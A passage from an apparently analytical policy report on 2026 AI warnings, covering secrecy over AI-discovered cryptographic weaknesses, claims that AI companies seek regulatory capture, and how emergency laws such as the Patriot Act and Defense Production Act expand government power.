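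Few people had time to work that out. That night, after a briefing, Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, told his followers to assume that the discoveries affected both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main methods for securing websites. Bitcoin uses elliptic curves to authorise payments, and its price fell by as much as 14% by the next morning, from about $59,300 to $50,900 (Torpey, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning*).

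The cryptocurrency market lost about $200 billion in 24 hours, more than 30 times what the thieves took from Binance. The two losses are not equivalent, because a theft is usually permanent and a fall in price may not be. The warnings also did not cause the whole decline, as bitcoin had already been losing value since September. But the timing suggests that a warning about finance can do financial damage even without an attack. Investors could sell together without sharing an AI model because they were all reading the same posts.

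### Who had confirmed it, and what outsiders could check

By 6 December, several authorities had endorsed parts of the story, but outsiders could check very little of it:

| Claim | Who supported it | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| The weaknesses exist | Both companies, US agencies and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | Nothing directly |
| The new post-quantum standards are safe from them | Both companies | The standards, but not the new attack |
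| RSA-2048, widely used in online finance, is unbroken | Two unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times | Nothing directly |
| A common type of elliptic curve is affected | The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, by inference, and an unnamed source of the security expert Bruce Schneier | Valsorda's reasoning, but not his conclusion |
| The public faces no immediate threat | Both companies, US agencies and the British centre | Whether any attack had come to light |

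Post-quantum standards are encryption methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. NIST, the US agency that sets civilian cryptography standards, did not name the weak algorithms. Soghoian (2026) writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that Valsorda had worked backwards from the list of methods the NSA wanted operators to remove. Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, understood that the experts who knew the details were sworn to secrecy.

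The supporters' backing is weaker evidence than it looks. Ollie Whitehouse, the British centre's chief technology officer, called the discovery new and valid, but the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse did not say whether British mathematicians had reproduced it. The best public evidence is that two rival companies found weaknesses separately, though the public cannot tell whether they found the same ones.

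Anthropic and OpenAI then brought forward their own systems' switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. The switch is expensive, and a company only seeking attention would have little reason to make it sooner. But the British centre kept its existing 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems, and Whitehouse said people "should not worry about their bank account security". Together, these decisions suggest that the flaw is real but that few attackers could use it soon.

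Anthropic had handled earlier discoveries more openly. In July 2026, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack by one of the company's models on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The cryptographer Matthew Green's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) pointed out that anyone could verify such an attack by running the code, which takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. Before Anthropic disclosed its impractical attack on the new encryption standards in November, it let an independent panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, examine the results. The panel calculated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, according to Martin's *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026). That ended rumours that the results would show the internet's encryption had collapsed.

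Neither HAWK nor the theoretical attack endangered working systems, so openness carried little risk. Publishing a usable attack on live systems would help criminals, and even naming the algorithm would show them where to look. A panel sworn to secrecy could still have examined the December findings and published a judgement of their severity. If the attack were already practical, independent cryptographers could also have created a new key and asked the companies to forge a signature for it. A successful forgery would prove the claim without revealing the method, although it would identify the weak algorithm. A panel would be the better check if the weakness were only theoretical.

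Secrecy is also a problem when the people who decide on it may benefit from it. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the US government closely on "what to disclose and when". Soghoian notes that nobody without access to classified information can tell whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses and was using them to spy. He argues that people from outside the intelligence agencies should take part in such decisions, and that the government's existing process for making them favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on mathematics. When the December statement appeared, Jay Clayton was both director of national intelligence and acting national cyber director (Sabin, 2026, *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again*), so he led both the agencies that gain from secret flaws and the office responsible for defending against them.

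Sabin also reports that security flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, had caused a similar panic in October but proved much harder to exploit than early warnings suggested. After several such episodes, people may ignore an accurate warning. An independent panel would help here too, because it could also say when a danger is small.

### The powers that followed

The SEC's main AI proposal under Gensler would have done little about the crisis he predicted. In July 2023 the commission proposed that brokers and investment advisers eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in software that predicts or guides investors' behaviour. For example, a broker that earns money from each trade might use an app that nudges customers to trade more often. But a fund's model can have no such conflict and still sell at the same time as every other fund's. Gensler acknowledged that such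 herding was hard to regulate, because most financial rules apply to one firm at a time.

Critics objected that the proposal defined the technology so broadly that it could cover a spreadsheet. It had gone through the usual public comment process, and a change of government was enough to end it. The SEC withdrew it in June 2025, under a new chair, along with 13 other proposals.

Britain and the European Union have acted to address financial firms' dependence on outside suppliers. A 2023 British law lets the Treasury designate a company as a critical third party, which financial regulators can then investigate and direct. The detailed rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any companies. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025. That November, European regulators named 19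 critical suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Regulators can inspect these suppliers. If one refuses to cooperate, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover a day for up to six months.

These are considerable powers, but warnings about AI did not create them. The European Commission proposed its law in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, mainly because banks were moving their systems to a few cloud companies. The rules help when a supplier fails, whether the cause is AI, a fire or an engineer's mistake, but they do not stop banks from choosing the same AI model.

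American officials relied on persuasion. In April 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to a meeting about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, Bloomberg reported. They wanted the banks to know about the danger and take precautions. Regulators often do this, and the meeting gave them no new authority, although a bank that was not invited had to wait for the news. The NSA's instructions of December 2026 were similarly limited. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the agency aimed them mainly at the government's most sensitive networks and their contractors. Commercial banks could treat them as advice.

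Nearly all of this is ordinary supervision, or the risk-based kind of precaution. None of the financial rules relied on emergency economic powers or bypassed a legislature. The exception is the secrecy about the cryptographic weaknesses. Security researchers routinely keep a flaw confidential while a company repairs it, but they often publish after a set deadline, commonly 90 days. Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government set no public date for disclosing what they had found, and no outside body had the authority to make them.

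## Whether the companies that warn gain from the rules they ask for

David Sacks and other critics say that AI companies warn of catastrophe to obtain rules that will hurt their competitors. To show that a particular rule is a case of regulatory capture in this sense, a critic has to establish three things:

- The rule costs rivals more than it costs the company that asked for it.
- The company helped to shape the rule.
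- The rule leaves the public worse off.

The economist George Stigler set out this classic version in 1971. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses a broader definition, which requires only industry influence and an outcome against the public interest. By that definition, a company that lobbied until a safety law had no force would also have engaged in regulatory capture, even if its rivals benefited just as much. Neither definition covers a company that asks for a useful law and happens to profit from it.

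Harm to the public is the hardest part to establish, because people disagree about what AI rules are for. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 goals, including harm prevention and economic competitiveness. A testing law that raises prices will seem worthwhile to someone who thinks AI may kill everyone, but harmful to someone who expects no catastrophe.

### How a fixed cost affects large and small companies

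Suppose a law requires every AI developer to carry out audits and risk assessments that cost $20 million a year, whatever the developer's size. In August 2026 Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, according to Kahn (2026) in Fortune. The table compares a lab of that size with two invented competitors, under this law and under one that covers only companies with at least $500 million in revenue.

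| Developer | Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no threshold | Cost as a share of revenue, $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large lab | $65 billion | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Medium-sized lab | $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Small lab | $50 million | 40% | 0% |

Without a threshold, the law could put the small lab out of business. The threshold removes that danger, but the share of revenue the medium-sized lab pays is still more than 100 times the large lab's. A company just under the threshold also has a reason to stay there, since one more sale could cost it $20 million.

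The example also shows a limit to Sacks's argument about fixed costs. Anthropic's strongest competitors include Google and OpenAI, and $20 million is a trivial sum for both. An audit requirement could protect Anthropic from potential future competitors, but it would do little to protect it from current ones.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both laws on frontier AI, use a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei cites them as laws that spare smaller companies, but according to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that the threshold frees them from extra compliance work. The start-ups could be right if, for example, large customers began to demand the same safety documents from every supplier.

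A limit on the pace of AI development has different effects from an audit. Amodei's proposed waiting period would apply only to a new model with much greater capabilities. A competitor that merely caught up with the leader might not have to wait, so the delay would fall mostly on the leader. But a law that made every lab progress at the same rate could keep the leader in first place. Whether a slowdown favours Anthropic therefore depends on details that Congress has not written.

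### How companies influence American policy

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with specialists in AI policy, among them congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers. They approached nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways in which an industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most for AI. These came up most often:

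| Channel of influence | What it involves | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding research and promoting scholars who agree | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or releasing only favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
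| Media capture | Sponsored articles, joint events and friendly relations with journalists | 7 |

The interviewees' examples of agenda-setting included claims that regulation would make America lose its race with China, and company safety policies that served as templates for law. One researcher described executives who told officials that engineers who really understand AI are not afraid of it, the opposite of a crisis warning. Wei and colleagues also cite a count of Washington lobbyists who worked on AI. In 2023 there were more than twice as many as the year before, and industry had hired 85% of them.

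Most of the experts worried that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said AI companies had not yet commercialised their products well enough to care about such barriers, which is no longer true of a company that earns $65 billion a year. The other's objection, that compliance costs hardly mattered beside billion-dollar training runs, has held up better.

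A former congressional staffer said that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, because competitors would then have to reach the same level while it avoided further spending. This account is closer to Karpf's complaint that Amodei's proposals would make other labs do what Anthropic already did.

The interviewees were not a random sample, and the counts measure how many of them named a channel of influence, not how much that channel changed any law. Most of them did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The interviews took place before the United States was enforcing any law on general-purpose AI, so nobody could examine who had gained from one.

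### How companies justify what they want

If fear were the industry's main tool, it should appear often in news reports about AI regulation. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms of capture, such as lobbying, the hiring of former officials and disregard for existing law, and found 249 instances. In 49 of the articles, they also found arguments that served to justify the companies' conduct.

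The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15, and appeals to the national interest came third. None of the 11 recurring arguments was that AI might cause a catastrophe. When companies appealed to the national interest, they used the fear of falling behind another country to argue for fewer rules.

Birhane and colleagues may have missed some warnings because of how they chose their articles. They took 75 from Reuters, all published around the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits between October 2023 and March 2025, so the sample ends well before the calls for a slowdown in 2026. They kept articles whose headlines contained at least one word from a list that included OpenAI, Google, Meta and Musk, but not Anthropic, "safety" or "risk".

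The other 25 came from a collection of articles about capture that experts had compiled. Lobbying appeared in 40% of these and in only 3% of the Reuters articles, so the choice of source made a large difference. The categories also drew on the history of tobacco, oil and drug companies. Those companies mostly resisted regulation, so the categories may be less suited to a company that asks for it.

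Two people read each of the 100 articles. At first they agreed on the full set of mechanisms in only 21 articles and did not agree on any mechanism in 35. They settled the differences by discussion. Birhane and colleagues say their study does not measure how much capture took place.

Even with these weaknesses, both studies count against the claim that the industry as a whole relies on fear. The industry's usual message to governments has been that AI is valuable and rules are a burden, though Anthropic could be an exception.

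### Whether a slowdown would suit Anthropic

In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested that money might be the real reason Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI were spending heavily to keep up with each other. A company that cuts its spending alone may lose customers to the others, but if all of them slow down together, they can all save money. Amodei's September essay gives this theory some support, since he wrote that coordination would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

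Anthropic's finances fit the theory less well. The company had just had two profitable quarters, and in November it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record. With that much cash, it did not need a truce to survive. Karpf had a different objection, remarking in his newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was very concerned about AI but not concerned enough to delay the IPO. Sam Altman had put off OpenAI's IPO, citing safety.

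In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Five months later Amodei still asked Congress for a power to block models, which is hard to explain if he expected it to be used only against competitors. But he may have wanted a predictable procedure in place of sudden orders, which would benefit Anthropic without harming anyone else.

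The training delay is the clearest sacrifice Anthropic has made. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would begin pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model in January instead of November. He said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company was also moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to work on safety and security.

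Amodei called the six-week training delay "substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Six weeks would be almost half of a three-month lead, but Anthropic gave up less than that, because its researchers kept working and customers could still buy every existing model. For this reason, the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay set back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days.

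Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Lifland thinks this matters more than the training delay. He estimates that if Anthropic kept it up, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. The mathematician Olle Häggström was scornful in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), comparing the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

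Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day it announced the delay, after dipping below their IPO price of $83 the week before, according to Parekh's *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026). Rumours that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption had spread over the same weekend, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was a response to the delay. Still, the price gives no sign that shareholders expected the delay to cost them much.

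The delay is therefore some evidence of sincerity, but not strong evidence, because a company that cared only about its reputation could have accepted the same delay. Transferring staff may be the larger sacrifice, since experienced researchers are scarce. Anthropic could reverse any of these steps on its own. After earlier temporary slowdowns at AI companies, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

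### Open-weight models

The accusation of capture is stronger for rules on open-weight models, because those models compete directly with Anthropic's products. A business that can run a free model on its own computers may not pay for Claude. Amodei told senators that open-source AI was "going down a very dangerous path". In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), Eric Miller, a regulatory adviser, argued that Amodei's proposals would push businesses that might use free models towards Anthropic, since only rich companies could afford independent testing. He compared this to letting makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generic ones.

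In July 2026 nearly every major technology company signed an open letter asking the Trump administration to protect open-source AI. Nvidia and Microsoft led it, and OpenAI joined after a short delay, but Anthropic did not sign, according to The AI Daily Brief. Not signing the letter is different from asking for a ban on open-source AI. The signatories had commercial interests too, since Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and Microsoft rents out computers to run them on.

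An open-weight model might fail a fair safety test that an equally capable closed model would pass. The developer of a closed model can block dangerous requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Once people have copied an open-weight model, its developer can do none of this, and users can remove the safeguards.

Such a test would burden Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic, but whether it would harm the public depends on what the blocked model could do. If the model could help someone make a pathogen, the public would probably be better off without it. If it only wrote software slightly better than last year's models, banning it would deprive people of a cheap product and protect companies that charge for access. To avoid regulatory capture, a legislator could limit the test to specific dangerous abilities and have someone other than a competing lab set the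 pass mark.

### The subscribers' antitrust suit

On 18 September 2026, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, which would give subscribers less for their money (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States.

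The plaintiffs' main evidence is that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's essay within hours of its publication on 12 September. They also cite the July statement in which employees of several labs asked for help to slow AI development. The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies agreed to carry out the idea, and public support for it is not necessarily such an agreement.

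The suit concerns a cartel, which, unlike regulatory capture, needs no rule or regulator. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, himself warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety.

Amodei had recognised the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation as part of a "conspiracy", but also asked why AI leaders would want rules that could bankrupt them. If the rules do carry that risk, it is harder to argue that they would make those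 leaders richer.

A waiver could cover only the exchange of information about dangerous incidents and test methods, with a government official present and a published record. Companies then couldn't use it to fix the pace of development in private. A waiver that let them agree on release dates would benefit them more, but would be harder to justify to the public.

### Who controls Anthropic

If a rule strengthened Anthropic, its leaders would gain influence as well as money. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees cannot directly own Anthropic stock, elects most of the board.

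This arrangement could let Anthropic make sacrifices that ordinary shareholders might refuse, such as delaying training for longer. If its leaders abandoned their safety promises, they would therefore find it harder to blame investors. But the trustees do not answer to voters or to a regulator, so the trust is no substitute for public oversight.

Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. This weakens the theory that they issue warnings to get rich, although the remaining fifth would still be a fortune. The pledge isn't evidence against the theory that they want power over how AI develops, and Amodei openly argues that a safety-minded company should be at the frontier so that it can influence the others.

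### What the companies warned of and which bills they backed

A company that uses fear to obtain strict rules should support strict bills. California's SB 1047 tested this in 2024. The bill would have required developers to adopt safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and to be able to shut those models down. It would also have let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

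| Company | What one of its leaders had said about danger | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei signed the 2023 statement on extinction | Sought amendments, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
| OpenAI | Altman signed the same statement | Opposed it and preferred federal rules |
| Google | Hassabis signed the same statement | Opposed it |
| xAI | Musk called for a moratorium in 2023 | Musk supported it |
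| Meta | Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, dismissed fears of extinction | Opposed it |

Two of the four companies whose leaders had warned of catastrophe opposed a bill meant to prevent one. They may have sincerely thought it badly drafted, but no comparable federal bill was close to passing. Earlier, a month after Altman asked the Senate for a licensing system, Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied the EU against treating general-purpose models as high-risk by default. Wei and colleagues say that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public.

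This record fits Kayser-Bril's theory better than Sacks's. Kayser-Bril's theory is that talk of a distant catastrophe helps companies avoid binding rules, while Sacks's is that it helps them obtain such rules. Anthropic's record fits Sacks's theory better, but no position on a bill could refute both theories.

The details of a law are better evidence of who gains from it. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic already published such plans, so compliance probably cost it less than it cost some competitors. Its support may also have helped the bill pass. But small companies avoid most of the burden and the public gets new information, so it is hard to argue that people are worse off. On the evidence so far, SB 53 suited Anthropic but does not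 amount to regulatory capture.

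## Whether warnings give governments lasting powers

Unlike a company, a government can act on a warning itself, and it may keep the powers it gains even after the danger has passed. The best-known account of how this happens is *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a study of the growth of American government by the economic historian Robert Higgs.

### The ratchet effect

In Higgs's account, the public demands action in a war or depression, and officials take on new tasks. They prefer orders and controls to taxes, because people notice a tax more easily than the cost of a price control. When the crisis ends, the government gives up some of its new powers but not all of them, a pattern known as the ratchet effect.

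Higgs gave several reasons why some powers outlast a crisis. New agencies have staff and clients who defend them, courts that approved a power during the crisis have set a precedent, and people come to see the controls as normal. Governments can also use old laws for new purposes. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to control dealings with Germany and its allies. In March 1933, in peacetime, President Franklin Roosevelt cited it when he closed every bank in the country.

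Crises don't always lead to lasting growth in government. The US federal government took over the railways in December 1917 but gave them back in March 1920. During the depression of the 1890s, it refused most demands to intervene, which Higgs attributed to a widespread belief in limited government.

The effect is also hard to measure, because governments grow in quiet times too. Suppose an agency has 1,000 staff before a crisis, 5,000 during it and 2,000 ten years after the crisis began. If the agency had already been growing by 5% a year, it would have reached about 1,630 at that rate without the crisis, so the ratchet accounts for only about 370 of the 1,000 added staff.

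### Emergency powers in many countries

Nine in ten constitutions contain provisions for emergencies, and the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compare these provisions. *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022) examines what happened after natural disasters. Among disasters of similar severity, more people died in countries whose constitutions gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. Basic rights suffered more where a government could declare an emergency more easily. Bjørnskov and Voigt had not expected extra powers to be associated with more deaths. They thought the most likely explanation was that some governments use a disaster as a pretext to gain power.

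Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 in *Autocratization by Decree* (2021). They found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If four in every hundred democracies would otherwise erode in a given year, seven in a hundred would erode under a state of emergency.

In both studies, a third factor could explain the result. An insurgency can damage a democracy and also prompt its government to declare an emergency, and a badly run state may have both a loose constitution and poor disaster relief. Neither study directly tests whether governments keep emergency powers, since a government can abuse a power for a year and then lose it. The American emergency over Covid-19, which President Trump declared in March 2020, ended in April 2023 when President Biden signed a congressional resolution terminating it.

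### American surveillance law after 2001

The USA PATRIOT Act is a better test because Congress set end dates for some of its powers and the record now covers a quarter of a century. President George W. Bush signed it on 26 October 2001, six weeks after the attacks on New York and Washington. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were due to expire on 31 December 2005.

Congress briefly extended the deadline for the 16 expiring provisions of the Patriot Act, then made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. It set new end dates for the other two. One allowed "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone. The other, Section 215, let investigators obtain business records relevant to a terrorism inquiry.

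From 2006 the government used Section 215 to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, relying on a reading of the law that a secret court had approved. Congress renewed the section several times before Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme to the public in June 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, then found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorised bulk collection, and Congress banned the practice the next month.

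Section 215 and the roving wiretap power lapsed in March 2020, when Congress and the president failed to agree on a renewal. Investigators could still use them in cases that had begun earlier, but new cases came under the narrower law from before 2001. In 2008 Congress had created another large power, which lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including messages Americans send them. Congress renewed that power in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

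Most of the powers Congress granted in 2001 therefore lasted, as Higgs would expect, but the most intrusive use of them ended. The sunset clauses helped by forcing legislators to vote again, but they did little good while the real use of the power was secret, and that changed only after a leak and a lawsuit.

### Who can declare a national emergency

Only the president can formally declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, as Gioino (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* after the senator's speech in December. A declaration makes available more than a hundred powers that Congress has already written into other statutes. The one the president uses most often is the power to block financial transactions with foreign people and governments, which is the basis of many sanctions.

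An emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it, and renewal is easy. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents renewed it for more than four decades. Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution, so opponents may need two-thirds of both chambers to override.

### The Defense Production Act

Much of what a president might do about AI does not require a declared emergency. The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) comes from the Korean War, and its main powers now fall into three groups. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), an overview by Congress's own research staff, the president can:

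- make a company accept a government contract and fill it ahead of other orders;
- use loans, purchases and subsidies to expand the supply of critical goods;
- set up voluntary agreements with industry and recruit executives for government service.

The third group, the general provisions, also includes a power to demand information from companies.

The Act's early history fits the ratchet closely. Congress originally granted seven kinds of authority. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let four of them expire in 1953: the powers to requisition property, set prices and wages, settle labour disputes, and control consumer and property loans. The other three are still law. The group counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and at least two lapses in the last 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in the autumn of 2025.

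Presidents have also found new uses for the powers that remained. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, describes how a wartime law has become a general tool of economic intervention under both parties. Trump used it for ventilators during the pandemic, and Biden used it for baby formula and clean energy. In October 2026 the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for oil refineries, and Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that money was also going to a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. Yet *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* (Farber, 2026) notes that the statute itself treats renewable energy as a defence priority. The law's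 broad definition of national defence let two presidents with opposite energy policies use it.

The sums have also grown. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the Act since fiscal year 2020, and the Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion for 2027 alone.

As of 3 December 2026, Congress had not renewed the DPA beyond 11 December. The Act has always had a sunset clause. The annual defence bill of December 2025 extended it to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A temporary funding law then extended it to 11 December, as the bill text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026) shows. Trump signed that law on 2 September. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that in early December Senate leaders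 were negotiating a package combining the next funding law with the defence bill. The package could carry another extension, but its terms were unsettled.

A bill that would extend the Act for longer, to September 2031, is also pending. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April. Under the bill, the president could give priority orders only during a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. At present he need only consider an order necessary for national defence and make certain findings about scarcity. The new condition would be a modest check, because the president declares two of those three kinds of emergency himself, but he would have to do so publicly. A version posted by the House Rules Committee (2026), drafted in June as an amendment to the defence bill, would also limit certain controls over the civilian market to one year, which the president could extend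 by up to 180 days after reporting to Congress.

The House bill would also loosen the Act's spending limits. The DPA fund could carry $2 billion into the next year instead of $750 million, and some large subsidies would no longer need an act of Congress. Each time a sunset clause brings a law up for renewal, legislators can widen its powers as well as narrow them.

### Biden's order of 2023

President Biden was the first to use the DPA to oversee AI developers. His Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, relied on the Act's power to demand information. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any known model had used by then. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the finished model from theft, and how it performed in safety tests.

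The order's stated reasons included a warning of catastrophe. Its definition of the models it covered included those that could help non-experts make biological weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks or evade human control. Its requirements were mild by comparison, since companies had to tell the government what they were doing but did not need permission, and the order gave no official the power to stop a model.

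Another part drew on emergency law. Biden asked for rules that would make American cloud companies identify foreign customers who trained large models, relying on a national emergency that Barack Obama had declared in 2015 over cyberattacks. As Roosevelt had done with the banks, Biden used an old grant of power for a purpose its drafters had not foreseen.

The reporting duty lasted less than 15 months. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Trump then kept the federal government largely out of the industry until early 2026, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. This is a clear case against the ratchet, because the duty rested on an executive order that a new president could revoke. The DPA remained, however, so a later president could impose the same duty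 as long as Congress keeps the Act in force.

### The unpublished framework of 2026

Trump changed course after Anthropic revealed the hacking abilities of its Mythos model in April 2026. Kevin Hassett, head of the White House National Economic Council, suggested that the government approve AI models the way it approves medicines. Industry and other White House officials resisted, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

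Trump signed a weaker measure, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the NSA and other agencies to create a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. In a post quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, David Sacks said an earlier draft had allowed 90 days. He called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because labs could comply without delaying a release.

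Participation is voluntary, and a clause bars reading the order as authorizing "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". According to an analysis in Just Security, Trump could not lawfully have created such a system through the order, because it cites no statute that would support one. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift from AI safety, meaning keeping models in line with human values, to protection against outside threats such as cyberattacks.

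Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) called the result a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners' use of Fable 5, and Anthropic had to withdraw both models from the public altogether. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July it received permission for a general release. Officials completed the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it.

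In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues that these steps together amount to licensing, though none does alone, because a company that has watched a rival lose its product is unlikely to refuse a request. The Foundation for American Innovation, on the other side of politics, had already reached this conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026), which was published on the day of OpenAI's restricted release and described a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

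Little is known for certain about the framework. In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) lists what remained unclear in October, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it and whether a participating company may share a model with foreign governments. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework. According to Axios, the framework relies on companies' wish to stay in the government's "good graces" and does not restrict open models once they are released.

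"De facto licensing" is a fair description of what happened to OpenAI in June and July, when the company waited for permission that no law required. It is less clear whether the practice covers every lab, because outsiders cannot read the rules and no company seems to have refused a request and let a court decide. Some secrecy makes sense, because developers could train their models to pass a published hacking test. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the test classified but publishing a simple threshold of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the review applies to them.

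Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to let presidents temporarily restrict a model, with public disclosure and court review. He worries that secret rules would allow favouritism. An administration could, for example, give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other's.

Nobody can yet tell whether this power will last. The next president could drop the framework as easily as Trump dropped Biden's order. The export controls have a firmer legal basis, a 2018 law that has no sunset clause and requires no declared emergency. If a future administration quietly kept using the framework, the public might not find out, as it did not with the phone records.

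### What Trump said about existing powers

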